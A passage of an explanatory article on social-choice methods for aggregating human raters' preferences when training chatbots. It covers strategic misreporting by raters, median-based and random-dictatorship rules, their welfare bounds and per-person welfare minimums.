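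Suppose the first rater claims to dislike friendliness as strongly as they like detail. The reported total for A falls to 0.5, so B wins. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can eliminate almost all of the benefit the best chatbot would have provided.

Ruling out such lies completely can also greatly reduce the average benefit a method achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with *k* raters achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, however much data it has. With 100 raters, the limit is 1%. The proof uses a classic result from voting theory, which implies that such a method must in effect either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

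Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates within the margins of error. If three raters put weights of 0, 1 and 1 on friendliness, the median is 1, and the first rater can't change it by claiming −1 or −100. The guarantee holds only if a chatbot can vary each feature independently of the others, which it couldn't do if more detail always meant more length.

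With *n* labels per rater and *d* features, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the labels cover possible behaviours, the loss compared with the best chatbot is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The second term grows with the number of raters and falls to the size of the first only when *n* reaches *k*³. For 100 raters, that is a million labels each, so the bound gives only a weak guarantee for datasets of realistic size. The method may still perform better than its bound.

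The median also underweights the strong preferences of a minority. If seven raters put a weight of 1 on detail and three put −5 on it, the average is −0.8, so brief answers would give more total benefit. But the median is 1, so the method chooses detailed answers. The first term in the bound relies on the median being close to the mean, which isn't true here.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies simpler strategyproof rules, assuming that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features. One rule settles each question by a separate vote that counts only which side each rater is on. Another, random dictatorship, picks a rater at random for each question and answers as that rater would. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating under either rule because neither counts the strength of a preference.

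Under random dictatorship, if seven raters prefer detailed answers and three prefer brief ones, users get brief answers 30% of the time. One malicious rater in 100 controls 1% of the answers. Random dictatorship is a reasonable compromise on matters of taste but a poor one on questions of fact. If every rater is right 80% of the time, the chatbot is also right 80% of the time, but a majority vote among many independent raters would almost always be right.

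Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss in total welfare from random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large when a few people care intensely about something and most mildly prefer the opposite. But the loss was limited in their four datasets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that standard pooled training behaves like random dictatorship if raters never err, every rater has the same share of the labels on each question, and the training questions match those the chatbot will face. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues that reaches the opposite conclusion: raters can gain by misreporting because pooled training resembles a Borda count, a voting rule that adds up points for each option. The disagreement probably comes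 from how the chatbot uses the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it chooses between answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so a small change in the labels makes a small change in its behaviour. If it instead always gives the highest-scoring answer, a few dishonest labels can change which answer it gives.

The guarantee for random dictatorship requires the developer to fix each rater's weight before seeing any labels, so it does not apply to a joint model, which estimates those weights from the labels. In a joint model, a rater can gain weight by answering honestly and then lie on another question, where the extra weight gives the lie more influence.

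Neither strategyproof rule ensures that a subgroup is better off. With chatbot preferences from 2,387 people, random dictatorship and pooled training both left some people worse off than a chatbot that chose at random. Maximizing total welfare subject to a minimum for each person, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, can prevent this. It in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Tighter minimums lowered average welfare, mostly because satisfying a small number of people greatly reduced the welfare of others. The minimums also depend on what people report, so a rater who exaggerates the harm could receive extra weight.
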